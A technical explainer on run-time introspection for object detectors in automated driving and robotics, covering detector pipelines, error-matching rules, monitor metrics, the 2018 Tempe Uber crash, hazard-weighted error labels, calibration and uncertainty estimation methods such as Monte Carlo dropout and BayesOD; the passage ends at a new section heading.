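# Introspection for object detection in automated driving and robotics

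## What an object detector does and what it means to monitor it

An object detector is a neural network that takes data from a camera or other sensor and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Automated cars and many mobile robots rely on detectors to identify what is around them. One of the worst errors a detector can make doesn't show in its output. If it misses the only pedestrian on a street, it returns the same empty list as it would for an empty street. Introspection means trying to catch detector errors while the vehicle is moving, when there is no correct answer to compare the output against. A separate monitor runs alongside the detector and raises an alarm when the output is probably wrong, so that the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

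### From camera frame to planner

In a typical automated driving system, sensors collect raw data, a perception stage turns the data into a description of the scene, and a control stage plans and steers. The object detector is part of the perception stage. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the detector of the same name. The design is old, but researchers still test monitors on it, and its steps are easy to follow.

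A camera frame first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image and turn its pixels into feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers, coarser than the image, in which each cell summarises a patch of the picture. The intermediate values inside the network are called activations, and many monitors use them as input. Next, a small network slides over the last feature map and evaluates nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every position, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it computes four corrections to the box's position and size, and an objectness score that rates whether the box contains an object of any kind or only background. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, so one image produces about 21,600 anchors. Faster R-CNN passes as few as 300 of the resulting candidate boxes to its second stage, which gives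 each one a class and a confidence score and adjusts the box again.

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same car. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily. A confidence threshold also removes boxes with low scores. Either step can make the detector miss a real object. Suppression may delete the box around a pedestrian half hidden behind another, and the box around a distant pedestrian may score just below the threshold.

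One-stage detectors skip the candidate stage and predict classes and boxes over the whole grid at once. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' paper on a widely used one-stage family, says that most convolutional detectors still need non-maximum suppression, while YOLO26 and the transformer-based DETR family do without it because they learn to give one box per object. A monitor that relies on candidate boxes or their suppression will therefore not work with every detector.

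The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links each object's boxes across successive frames into a track and can bridge a short gap in the detections. The planner uses these tracks to choose a path and a speed. If an object never gets a box, the tracker creates no track for it. As Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM*, the planner then receives no explicit indication that anything is missing.

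Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space instead of a grid of pixels. *Comparative study of subset selection methods for rapid prototyping* (2023) sorts lidar detectors into those that work on the raw points, those that first divide space into cells, and hybrids. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) presents a cell-based network that divides the ground plane into small cells, collects the points above each cell into a vertical column, or pillar, and encodes each pillar as a short list of learned numbers. *PointPillars Backbone Type Selection For Fast and Accurate LiDAR Object Detection* (2022) describes the result as a "pseudo-image" of the scene from above. An ordinary two-dimensional convolutional network can process this pseudo-image, and a final stage outputs three-dimensional cuboids instead of flat boxes. From the pseudo-image onward,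 a monitor can use much the same kinds of data as in a camera detector, although the input is sparser.

### When a box counts as correct

Whether a detector has missed something depends on a matching rule. In testing, researchers compare the detector's boxes with the ground truth, meaning annotations of what is really in the scene. The usual rule for camera images uses intersection over union:

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

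If the true box around a car is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 20 pixels sideways, the two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67, so the detection counts as correct at the customary threshold of 0.5. If the shift is 40 pixels, they share 6,000 pixels out of 14,000, and the IoU is 0.43. The prediction then counts as both a missed object and a false detection, even though the box covers more than half of the car.

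The threshold is a convention, and the choice of matching rule can change which detections count as errors. For lidar, *TRIM* (Yatbaz and colleagues) matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground and accepts anything within 3 metres. A box half a metre to the side of a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide would pass this test but fail on IoU (about 0.09). A box 2.5 metres off would also pass, though that distance may separate a person on the pavement from one in the lane. *TRIM* also counts only objects up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Error rates from experiments with different rules are not comparable, and neither are monitors trained under those rules.

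The standard overall score of a detector is mean average precision, or mAP. The calculation starts by sorting all detections of one class by confidence score and accepting them one by one from the top. At each step, precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Averaging precision over the levels of recall gives the class's average precision, and the mean over classes is the mAP. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, a standard benchmark. False and badly placed boxes lower the score as well as missed objects, so a score of 57.5 does not mean that the model misses 42.5% of objects.

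The network learns to produce the confidence scores that rank the list of boxes, and boxes with a score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten. Each score also belongs to a box, so if the detector misses an object and outputs no box for it, there is no low score to indicate the miss.

When used for introspection, mAP can hide missed objects. Suppose a frame contains ten cars and two pedestrians, and the detector finds all the cars but only one pedestrian. With no false boxes, average precision is 1.0 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, so the mAP is 0.75. A monitor trained to flag frames with an mAP below 0.6 would not flag this one. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling a frame an error if any annotated object has no matching detection of its class at an IoU of 0.5. But it uses broad classes, merging pedestrians, cyclists and riders into "People",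 so a cyclist detected as a pedestrian does not count as an error in its tests.

### Errors of the detector and errors of the monitor

A monitor can also be wrong, so "false negative" can mean either an object that the detector missed or a detector error that the monitor missed. Separate terms for the monitor avoid this ambiguity. Monitor recall is the share of erroneous frames (or objects) that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of error-free frames (or objects) that it flags.

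Yatbaz and colleagues tested the best version of the *TRIM* monitor on 6,019 lidar frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The detector had missed at least one relevant object in 918 of them. With the alarm threshold set low enough for 95% recall, the monitor's false alarm rate was 75.9%.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed an object (918 frames) | 873 errors caught | 45 errors missed by the monitor |
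| Detector missed nothing (5,101 frames) | 3,870 false alarms | 1,230 frames rightly passed |

Fewer than one in five alarms corresponds to a real miss. Flagging frames at random would be right about 15% of the time, so the monitor adds little at this setting. At 50% recall the false alarm rate drops to 23.9%, but the monitor fails to flag half of the errors. These figures are also slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test frames, which isn't possible on the road.

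AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen erroneous frame a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The *TRIM* monitor reaches 0.704. The same researchers got 0.436, worse than chance, when they used the detector's highest confidence score in each frame and treated a low value as a warning. Their likely explanation is that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score.

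A monitor's AUROC does not show how well it performs at the single threshold a vehicle will use. On KITTI, another driving dataset, Keser and Knoll compared their monitor, which uses several layers of a DETR detector, with a simpler one that uses only the last backbone layer. Their monitor had the higher AUROC, 0.912 against 0.891. But at the thresholds used, it missed 21% of the erroneous frames, while the simpler monitor missed 6%. For a safety argument, these miss rates and the false alarms at each threshold matter more than AUROC.

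Ground-truth annotations also miss some objects. In some of the false alarms that Keser and Knoll show, the detector had correctly found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the annotators had left out.

### Checking without the right answer

All of these measures need annotations, which exist only in testing. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain why this sets perception apart from most of what engineers monitor. An ordinary run-time check only needs to read the state of the system and compare it with a rule. For example, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. No comparable measurement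 shows whether the detector has missed a pedestrian. If a component on board could reliably report whether a pedestrian is there, the vehicle would use it as its detector.

A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence of the detector's errors. Cheng and colleagues name four sources: redundancy, such as a second sensor; domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion; consistency over time; and the inner workings of the network. The first three would work for any perception software, while the last applies only to neural networks. Each can suggest that the detector missed an object, reported one that wasn't there, or got an object's class or size wrong.

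Monitoring a detector is different from looking for a broken sensor. A lidar that stops sending data or a camera with dead pixels departs from a known specification, and Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to established safety engineering under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. But a detector can miss a cyclist even when every component works as designed, because its training data contained too few scenes of that kind. The two tasks still overlap, because sensor noise and fog degrade the detector's input image, and Ferreira and colleagues count both among the threats that a perception monitor has to handle.

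*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, defines introspection as a mechanism that continuously monitors perception to detect erroneous decisions at run time. This covers errors on familiar inputs as well as the recognition of out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. The run-time requirement is demanding. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception module that processes ten frames a second and continuously fails to find an object. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between frames, so if a monitor needs five frames to raise the alarm, the car travels about 7 metres before braking can begin.

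Other papers call the same thing "self-assessment", "integrity monitoring" or "run-time monitoring", and a few give "introspection" another meaning. Ferreira and colleagues reserve it for models that learn to predict failures from the input. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) uses it for examining a network's internals to understand or debug it, which need not happen on the road.

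### What a monitor reads and how it decides

According to the survey by Yatbaz and colleagues, designers of a monitor choose what it takes as input and what it does with that input. The input can be the raw sensor data, the detector's activations, the detector's final output, or some combination.

A monitor that reads only the sensor data is independent of the detector, so another team can build it and it still works if the detector is replaced. That independence also makes it harder to predict which images a particular detector will get wrong. The detector's activations carry far more information about its errors, but there are a great many of them, and Ferreira and colleagues find no agreed guidance on which layer to use. The detector's output takes little computation to read and is exactly what the planner receives, but it holds the least detail. Most of the methods in the survey by Yatbaz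 and colleagues use data from a single point in the pipeline, although combining several seems the obvious remedy.

For the second choice, the survey distinguishes four families of monitors. Confidence or uncertainty monitors apply a threshold to the detector's raw or corrected scores, or to the spread of its results over several runs. Performance monitors use another model to estimate the detector's mAP or a similar measure on the current input, and raise an alarm when the estimate is too low. Inconsistency monitors compare sources that should agree, such as the detector and the tracker or the left and right cameras, and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Past-experience monitors keep a record of the detector's performance and look up how it did in the same place, in similar-looking scenes or with similar activation patterns.

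Other surveys divide the field differently. Ferreira and colleagues first separate internal mechanisms, in which the network itself learns to signal uncertainty, from external monitors. They then sort the external monitors by whether they use inputs, internal representations, outputs or other sensors. Schotschneider and colleagues cover only external monitors that leave the network unmodified, and divide them into inputs, internal representations and outputs. A monitor that estimates mAP from activations therefore belongs under performance prediction in one scheme and internal representations in another. *TRIM*, which shares two authors with the survey, cites the four families but replaces the past-experience heading with one for activation-based methods when reviewing recent work.

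## Which detection errors are dangerous

In Yatbaz and colleagues' *TRIM* tests, the monitored detector missed a relevant object in 15% of frames. Many of those misses were probably harmless, and a car that braked for every one would hardly be drivable. Whether an error can hurt someone depends on the kind of error, where the object is, how fast the vehicle is going and how long the error lasts.

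### How a detection can go wrong

A missed object is the most obvious danger, because the planner may steer the vehicle into it. If the detector reports an object in the vehicle's lane where there is none, the vehicle may brake hard for no reason, and the driver behind may not stop in time. If the detector finds an object but assigns it the wrong class, the planner can still account for the object but may predict its path wrongly, for instance by predicting that a pedestrian will follow the lane as a car would.

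A misplaced box gives the wrong position for an object and can also distort its apparent speed. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second places an oncoming car correctly in one frame and half a metre too far away in the next. The car then appears to be approaching 5 metres per second (18 km/h) slower than it really is. A tracker smooths out one such jump, but a run of them can still distort its speed estimate. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle waiting to turn left. If repeated location errors produce a wrong speed for the oncoming car, the vehicle may turn into its path.

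Any of these errors can last for one frame, persist for seconds or flicker on and off. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which tests driving systems by inserting artificial perception errors, finds that the danger depends strongly on this timing, and that the odds of an accident rose to about 8.5 times the baseline when the probability of an inserted error reached 50%. Because this figure multiplies the odds rather than the probability, a baseline risk of 5% would rise to about 31%. The real cases the paper lists include Waymo vehicles failing to detect low obstacles such as chains, and intermittent tracking errors that led to recalls of Zoox vehicles.

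### An error is not yet a hazard

A detector might overlook a parked car behind a crash barrier, or a pedestrian standing in the vehicle's lane 20 metres ahead. Either error adds one missed object to the detector's statistics, but only the pedestrian affects how the vehicle should drive.

How long the miss lasts matters just as much. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) consider a vehicle approaching a stopped car. Their tracker drops the stopped car after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second and 40 km/h, figures from the same study, the vehicle travels 1.1 metres during a one-frame miss, and the tracker retains the stopped car. A two-second miss lasts 20 frames, more than the 14 that lead to a crash. If the tracker dropped objects sooner or the vehicle were moving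 faster, it would take fewer misses to cause a crash.

The same error rate can also be more dangerous in some places than in others. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which, at high speed, a given probability of perception failure does more harm on open stretches of road than at intersections. At low speed, it does more harm at intersections. The result comes from a model rather than crash records, but it suggests that a single error rate for all driving is a poor guide to risk.

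### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry street with working streetlights. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed timeline of what the system recorded about the woman.

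The system combined data from lidar, radar and cameras. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, the system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of the class "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

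| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
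| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking steadily from left to right. Her past positions would have shown this, but the system discarded them each time it changed her classification. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. The system did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

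The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had also programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

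A monitor that looks only for missing boxes might not have raised an alert. The system registered an object from 5.6 seconds before impact onward and reported no sensor or system failure. The table shows the combined result of several sensors, so a single detector may have missed her. But in the forward camera's recording, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Annotators can't mark someone they can't see, so a monitor trained on labels from such images would have learned to treat the earlier frames as correct.

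A monitor that detected repeated changes of class might have done better. The class had already changed several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that full braking begun about two seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time. An alarm would have helped only if the car or the operator had acted on it at once, and one crash can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary trips.

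After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. Uber then ran a newer version on the recorded sensor data and told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The newer version included other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much the tracking change alone would have helped.

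### When a frame counts as an error

Researchers who train or test a monitor have to decide which frames to label as errors, and a monitor learns to flag the kinds of frames they label. They could count a frame as an error if its mAP is below some threshold, if the detector misses any object, if it misses any person, or if it misses any object in the corridor ahead of the vehicle. The table applies these four rules to four invented frames, using an mAP threshold of 0.6 and the *TRIM* corridor, which extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The first three frames contain no false boxes.

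| Invented frame | mAP below 0.6 | Any missed object | Any missed person | Any miss in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cars and two cyclists found; the only pedestrian missed, 15 m ahead in the lane | No (0.67) | Error | Error | Error |
| One of two cars missed, parked behind a barrier 10 m to the side | Error (0.50) | Error | No | No |
| Two cars found; one of four pedestrians missed, a child running towards the road, 28 m ahead and 7 m to the side | No (0.88) | Error | Error | No |
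| Two cars found, plus a false car in the lane with a lower score than either | No (1.00) | No | No | No |

The mAP rule does worst here. It passes the first frame because perfect scores for cars and cyclists offset a score of zero for pedestrians, and it flags the frame with the harmless parked car.

Counting any missed object flags all three misses, including the parked car. The missed-person rule excludes the parked car, but it would also exclude a missed lorry stopped in the lane. The corridor rule does not flag the frame with the child. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 28 metres in two seconds, and a child running at 3 metres per second would by then be in front of the car, about a metre from its centre line. A wider corridor would include the child, but it would also include more people who are staying on the pavement.

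None of the rules flags the false car. The labels used by Yatbaz and colleagues and by Keser and Knoll count only missed objects, so they mark a frame as correct if its only fault is a false box. Even mAP stays at 1.0, because a false box that ranks below every correct one doesn't lower precision at any level of recall. Training on such labels doesn't directly teach a monitor to warn of phantom braking.

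The confidence threshold also matters. *TRIM* counts an object as detected even if its box has a confidence score as low as 0.1. A planner that ignored boxes below, say, 0.3 would miss objects labeled as detected.

The errors in the Tempe crash would be judged differently under these rules. The *TRIM* rule separates eight classes of road user, so classifying the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle would count as a miss. Under Keser and Knoll's broader classes, labelling her as a cyclist would count as correct. The *TRIM* corridor would also have excluded her at first, because when radar first detected her she was about 107 metres ahead and, judging by the lane widths, some 9 metres to the side of the car's path. At its speed, the car would cover 50 metres in only about two and a half seconds.

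### Measuring errors by their consequences

A safety zone is the simplest way to give dangerous errors more weight. Salay and colleagues use misses within 20 metres of the vehicle as an example. A fixed distance can't suit every speed. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 83 metres from 100 km/h. The zone should therefore grow with speed and allow for people and other vehicles outside it that are moving towards the vehicle's path.

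Another approach is to see whether the error would change what the vehicle does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to plan like the drivers in nuScenes, the driving dataset also used for *TRIM*. From the map and two seconds of detected objects, it estimates how likely the car is to be in each 30-centimetre cell of a grid at moments over roughly the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, then compare the two sets of probabilities:

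PKL = sum over future moments of KL(plan with true objects ‖ plan with detected objects)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, which is zero when they are the same. For example, a simplified planner that can only stop or drive on might give stopping a probability of 0.9 when a pedestrian is ahead. If the detector misses the pedestrian and that probability falls to 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses the parked car behind the barrier, the plan doesn't change, so the divergence is zero.

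To test PKL, the researchers removed five vehicles at a time from the true scenes. PKL rose more when those vehicles were close or fast, while the standard nuScenes score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties, hardly changed. One of the real errors with the highest PKL was a false detection directly in front of the car, which made the truck ahead seem to be moving backwards. False pedestrians on the pavement barely raised PKL while the car was waiting at a traffic light.

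Philion and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of noisy detections for 75 scenes and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL rather than the nuScenes score. This evidence is limited because the researchers chose only scenes where the two scores disagreed, and they doubted that all the workers understood the task. Matching the workers' judgments more often than one other score also doesn't show that PKL predicts crashes.

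PKL measures how much the plan changes, not whether the change makes it more dangerous. In the simplified example, a false pedestrian on an empty road swaps the two sets of probabilities and also scores 1.76, although a needless stop is usually much less serious than hitting someone. The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a similar measure, warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Because PKL needs ground truth, a vehicle couldn't calculate it on the road, but researchers could use it to label training frames for a monitor.

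Neither a zone nor a single PKL value describes a sequence of errors that leads to a crash. Salay and colleagues do this with what they call a hazardous misperception pattern. It combines a driving scenario in which a wrong move would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would cause that move. In the left-turn example, the scenario is a vehicle waiting to turn as another car approaches, and the pattern is any run of misses or location errors that makes the road seem clear. The probability of a crash then splits into three parts that engineers can estimate separately:

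P(crash through this pattern) = P(scenario) × P(error pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

Salvi and colleagues apply this to the stopped car. They assume one stopped car every 500 metres, which at 1.1 metres per frame gives a scenario probability of 0.0022. They set the detector's error rate at 0.23 and assume that every error ends in a crash. The product is about 0.0005 per frame, or one crash every three and a quarter minutes at ten frames a second. They intend this as a cautious upper bound, but it is too high to be much use for judging real risk, partly because it uses a single-frame error rate, although a crash in their own scenario takes 14 misses in a row.

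The error rate per frame isn't enough to predict how often errors will occur in many frames in a row, because that also depends on whether the errors share a cause. Suppose a detector misses stopped cars in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 in a row is one in a hundred trillion. But if they all come from one car in ten that the detector misses in every frame, perhaps because of its shape or paint, then one encounter in ten produces 14 misses in a row. Salay and colleagues make the same distinction between location errors caused by rain or snow, which they treat as independent from frame to frame, and those caused by a car's reflective surface, which persist.

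Labels based on such patterns would better match the errors a monitor should catch, but would provide few training examples. Salay and colleagues note that developers build detectors to work well in these scenarios, so hazardous sequences are rare and hard to measure. They suggest looking separately at conditions that make errors more likely, such as bad weather or poor light, and inserting errors into simulated drives to see how many end in a crash. Labelling every missed object gives a monitor far more training data, but much of it concerns misses like the parked car behind the barrier.

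## Uncertainty estimates for object classes and boxes

Neural networks often give wrong answers high confidence scores, so a monitor can't reliably catch wrong boxes with a simple threshold on the score. Researchers have tried to correct the scores, or to add other measures of uncertainty that rise when the detector is wrong. Yatbaz and colleagues note in their survey that most of this work goes into making the confidence values realistic rather than into the monitor itself.

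### Introspective classifiers

*Knowing When We Don't Know* (Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, 2013) argued that, besides high precision and recall, a robot's classifier needs "introspective capacity", which means that its output should show high uncertainty when it makes a mistake.

This matters because a robot weighs how likely each outcome is against how bad it would be. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for no reason. A robot that minimises its expected loss drives on only if the probability of a pedestrian is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If there is a pedestrian and the classifier gives a probability of 30%, the classifier is wrong but the robot still stops, whereas at 0.01% the robot drives on.

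In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues tested the idea on seven types of classifier that predate today's neural detectors. They trained each one to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, and all seven scored perfectly on new images of those two signs. They then showed the classifiers five kinds of sign absent from the training data and measured the normalised entropy of the output, which is 0 if one class gets all the probability and 1 if the classes share it equally. LogitBoost, which learns a single boundary between the classes, averaged between 0.01 and 0.06, so it labelled the unfamiliar signs with near certainty. Three classifiers based on Gaussian processes, which average over many boundaries that fit the training data, scored between 0.54 and 0.93. Those boundaries diverge far from the training examples, so the averaged prediction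 moves towards equal probability for both classes.

High uncertainty on errors is only useful if correct answers have lower uncertainty. In the same study, a random forest gave nearly all its outputs probabilities close to 0.5, so it was uncertain about its correct answers as well as its mistakes. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 40% of the pedestrians in one test, while most of the other classifiers missed about 13%.

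### Calibration of class and position

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced a measure of this called the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE. In its simplest form, it sorts boxes into groups with similar scores and compares each group's mean score with its precision:

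D-ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all boxes) × |mean score − precision|

Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes. Sixty have a mean score of 0.9, and 48 of them are correct, a precision of 0.8. The other 40 have a mean score of 0.3, and 16 are correct, a precision of 0.4. The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1. The detector is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

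D-ECE treats a box that barely matches an object the same as a perfect one. The location-aware version, LaECE, gives partial credit. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a credit that falls from 1 for a box centred exactly on the object to 0 for one 2 metres off. If the 48 correct boxes in the first group are half a metre off on average, their average credit is 0.75. The average over the whole group, including incorrect boxes, is then 0.6, and its gap from the mean score grows from 0.1 to 0.3. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the original LaECE, which uses IoU for the credit, and warns that large numbers of low-confidence boxes can distort the result.

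The matching rule also affects which detector looks better calibrated. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector FCOS had similar calibration errors on one dataset when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, but FCOS had a much lower error at 0.75.

Engineers can correct a detector's scores after training, for example with isotonic regression. This method uses annotated images that the detector wasn't trained on to fit a non-decreasing step function from raw scores to observed precision. At run time, the monitor only has to look up each score in that function. Other methods build calibration into training, but this may not be worth the effort. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports a finding by Kuzucu and colleagues that isotonic regression beat one such method, Cal-DETR, by more than 7 percentage points of D-ECE on COCO.

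A calibrated score is not necessarily a good error detector. If 70% of a detector's boxes are correct and every box has a score of 0.7, calibration is perfect, but the scores can't be used to tell correct boxes from wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. Isotonic regression can't fix this, because the rising curve it fits never puts a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one. To separate correct boxes from wrong ones better, a monitor needs information that the score doesn't contain.

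### Two kinds of uncertainty

*BayesOD* (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, 2019) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input. A pedestrian 80 metres away may cover only a few blurred pixels, and more training images would not make those pixels clearer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, which leave several versions of the model equally plausible. A detector trained without images of people in wheelchairs may give erratic results for them, and adding such images would help. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues used this approach by having a person label the examples on which a classifier was most uncertain.

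Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty by running the same image through the network several times. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. If they leave it on, each pass uses a slightly different network and gives slightly different probabilities and boxes. The average of the passes is the prediction, and their spread measures the epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble does the same with several separately trained networks that started from different random weights.

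Suppose three passes each give a probability p that an object is a pedestrian. The entropy of each probability, in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The mutual information is the entropy of the mean probability minus the mean of the three entropies, and it measures how much the passes disagree.

| Probabilities in three passes | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Mutual information |
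|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A monitor that used only the mean could not tell these cases apart. In the first, the passes disagree, which suggests a gap in the training data. In the second, every pass gives a probability of 0.5, as one would expect for a blurred image. The passes can also agree on a wrong answer. If all three gave a real pedestrian a probability of 0.02, the mutual information would be zero and the entropy of the mean only 0.14 bits.

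For noise in the box position, a network can learn to output a variance σ² along with each coordinate. If the true coordinate is y and the predicted one is ŷ, training minimises

(y − ŷ)² ÷ 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises large errors that come with a small variance, and the second stops the network from making every variance large. For an error of 1 metre, the sum is 1.31 with a variance of 0.25, 0.50 with a variance of 1, and 0.82 with a variance of 4. It is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to output larger variances for the kinds of object it tends to misplace. This method needs only one pass through the network and no extra annotations. But because the variance is learned, it may be wrong for objects unlike those in the training data.

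### Grouping samples into objects

An image classifier gives one prediction per pass, so averaging predictions across passes is easy. A detector gives a list of boxes that may differ in length and order between passes, so the monitor first has to match the boxes that belong to the same object.

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use dropout in this way for object detection. The method put boxes from different passes in the same group if their IoU was at least 0.95. A looser threshold, such as 0.8, often grouped boxes around neighbouring objects together, but the stricter one could split the boxes around one object into several groups. In one image, a single pass gave 9 boxes, while 42 passes gave 393 boxes in 29 groups.

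The method was tested on 30,000 computer-generated indoor images containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of which the detector had not learned. The standard detector mistook unknown objects for known ones 18,331 times. With ten dropout passes and a limit on entropy, it did so 8,225 times at the same F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. An entropy limit on a single ordinary pass reduced the number to 12,638, so dropout accounts for only part of the improvement. Each pass took 0.05 seconds, so ten took half a second.

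Miller and colleagues grouped boxes after non-maximum suppression. Harakeh and colleagues argue that suppression discards most of the evidence about the box's position. Their method, BayesOD, clusters the overlapping boxes before suppression and combines them, giving more weight to boxes with a smaller variance. Suppose one box places an object's left edge at pixel 100 with a variance of 4, and another at pixel 106 with a variance of 8. The combined edge is at pixel 102, and its variance is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/8), or about 2.7. BayesOD also combines the boxes' class probabilities.

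The calculation assumes that the boxes' errors are independent, which is doubtful for boxes from the same network and image. Fifty boxes with a variance of 4 each would give a combined variance of 0.08, even if a shadow had shifted them all in the same direction.

Even so, combining the boxes made a large difference in tests on COCO. Harakeh and colleagues used uncertainty to separate correct boxes from incorrect ones and measured the error rate at the best threshold. A lower rate is better, and 50% is chance.

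| Version | Error using box uncertainty | Error using class uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Full BayesOD, 10 dropout passes | 30.2% | 24.1% |
| One pass, predicted variance only | 29.0% | 25.6% |
| Dropout passes, no predicted variance | 35.9% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary suppression instead of combining | 43.2% | 25.1% |

Dropout contributed little. Leaving it out slightly improved the box uncertainty estimates and slightly worsened the class uncertainty estimates. The methods with ten passes ran about four times slower than those with one. Dropout also did badly in unfamiliar surroundings, where a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be most useful. When the researchers trained detectors on Berkeley Deep Drive and tested them on KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, every method with dropout had a lower mAP than the two without it.

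*Virtual Reality via Object Pose Estimation and Active Learning* (2022) also uses BayesOD, on a flying robot with a manipulator arm. It combines BayesOD with a one-stage detector because that detector could run in real time on a small onboard computer.

### Predicting the IoU of each box

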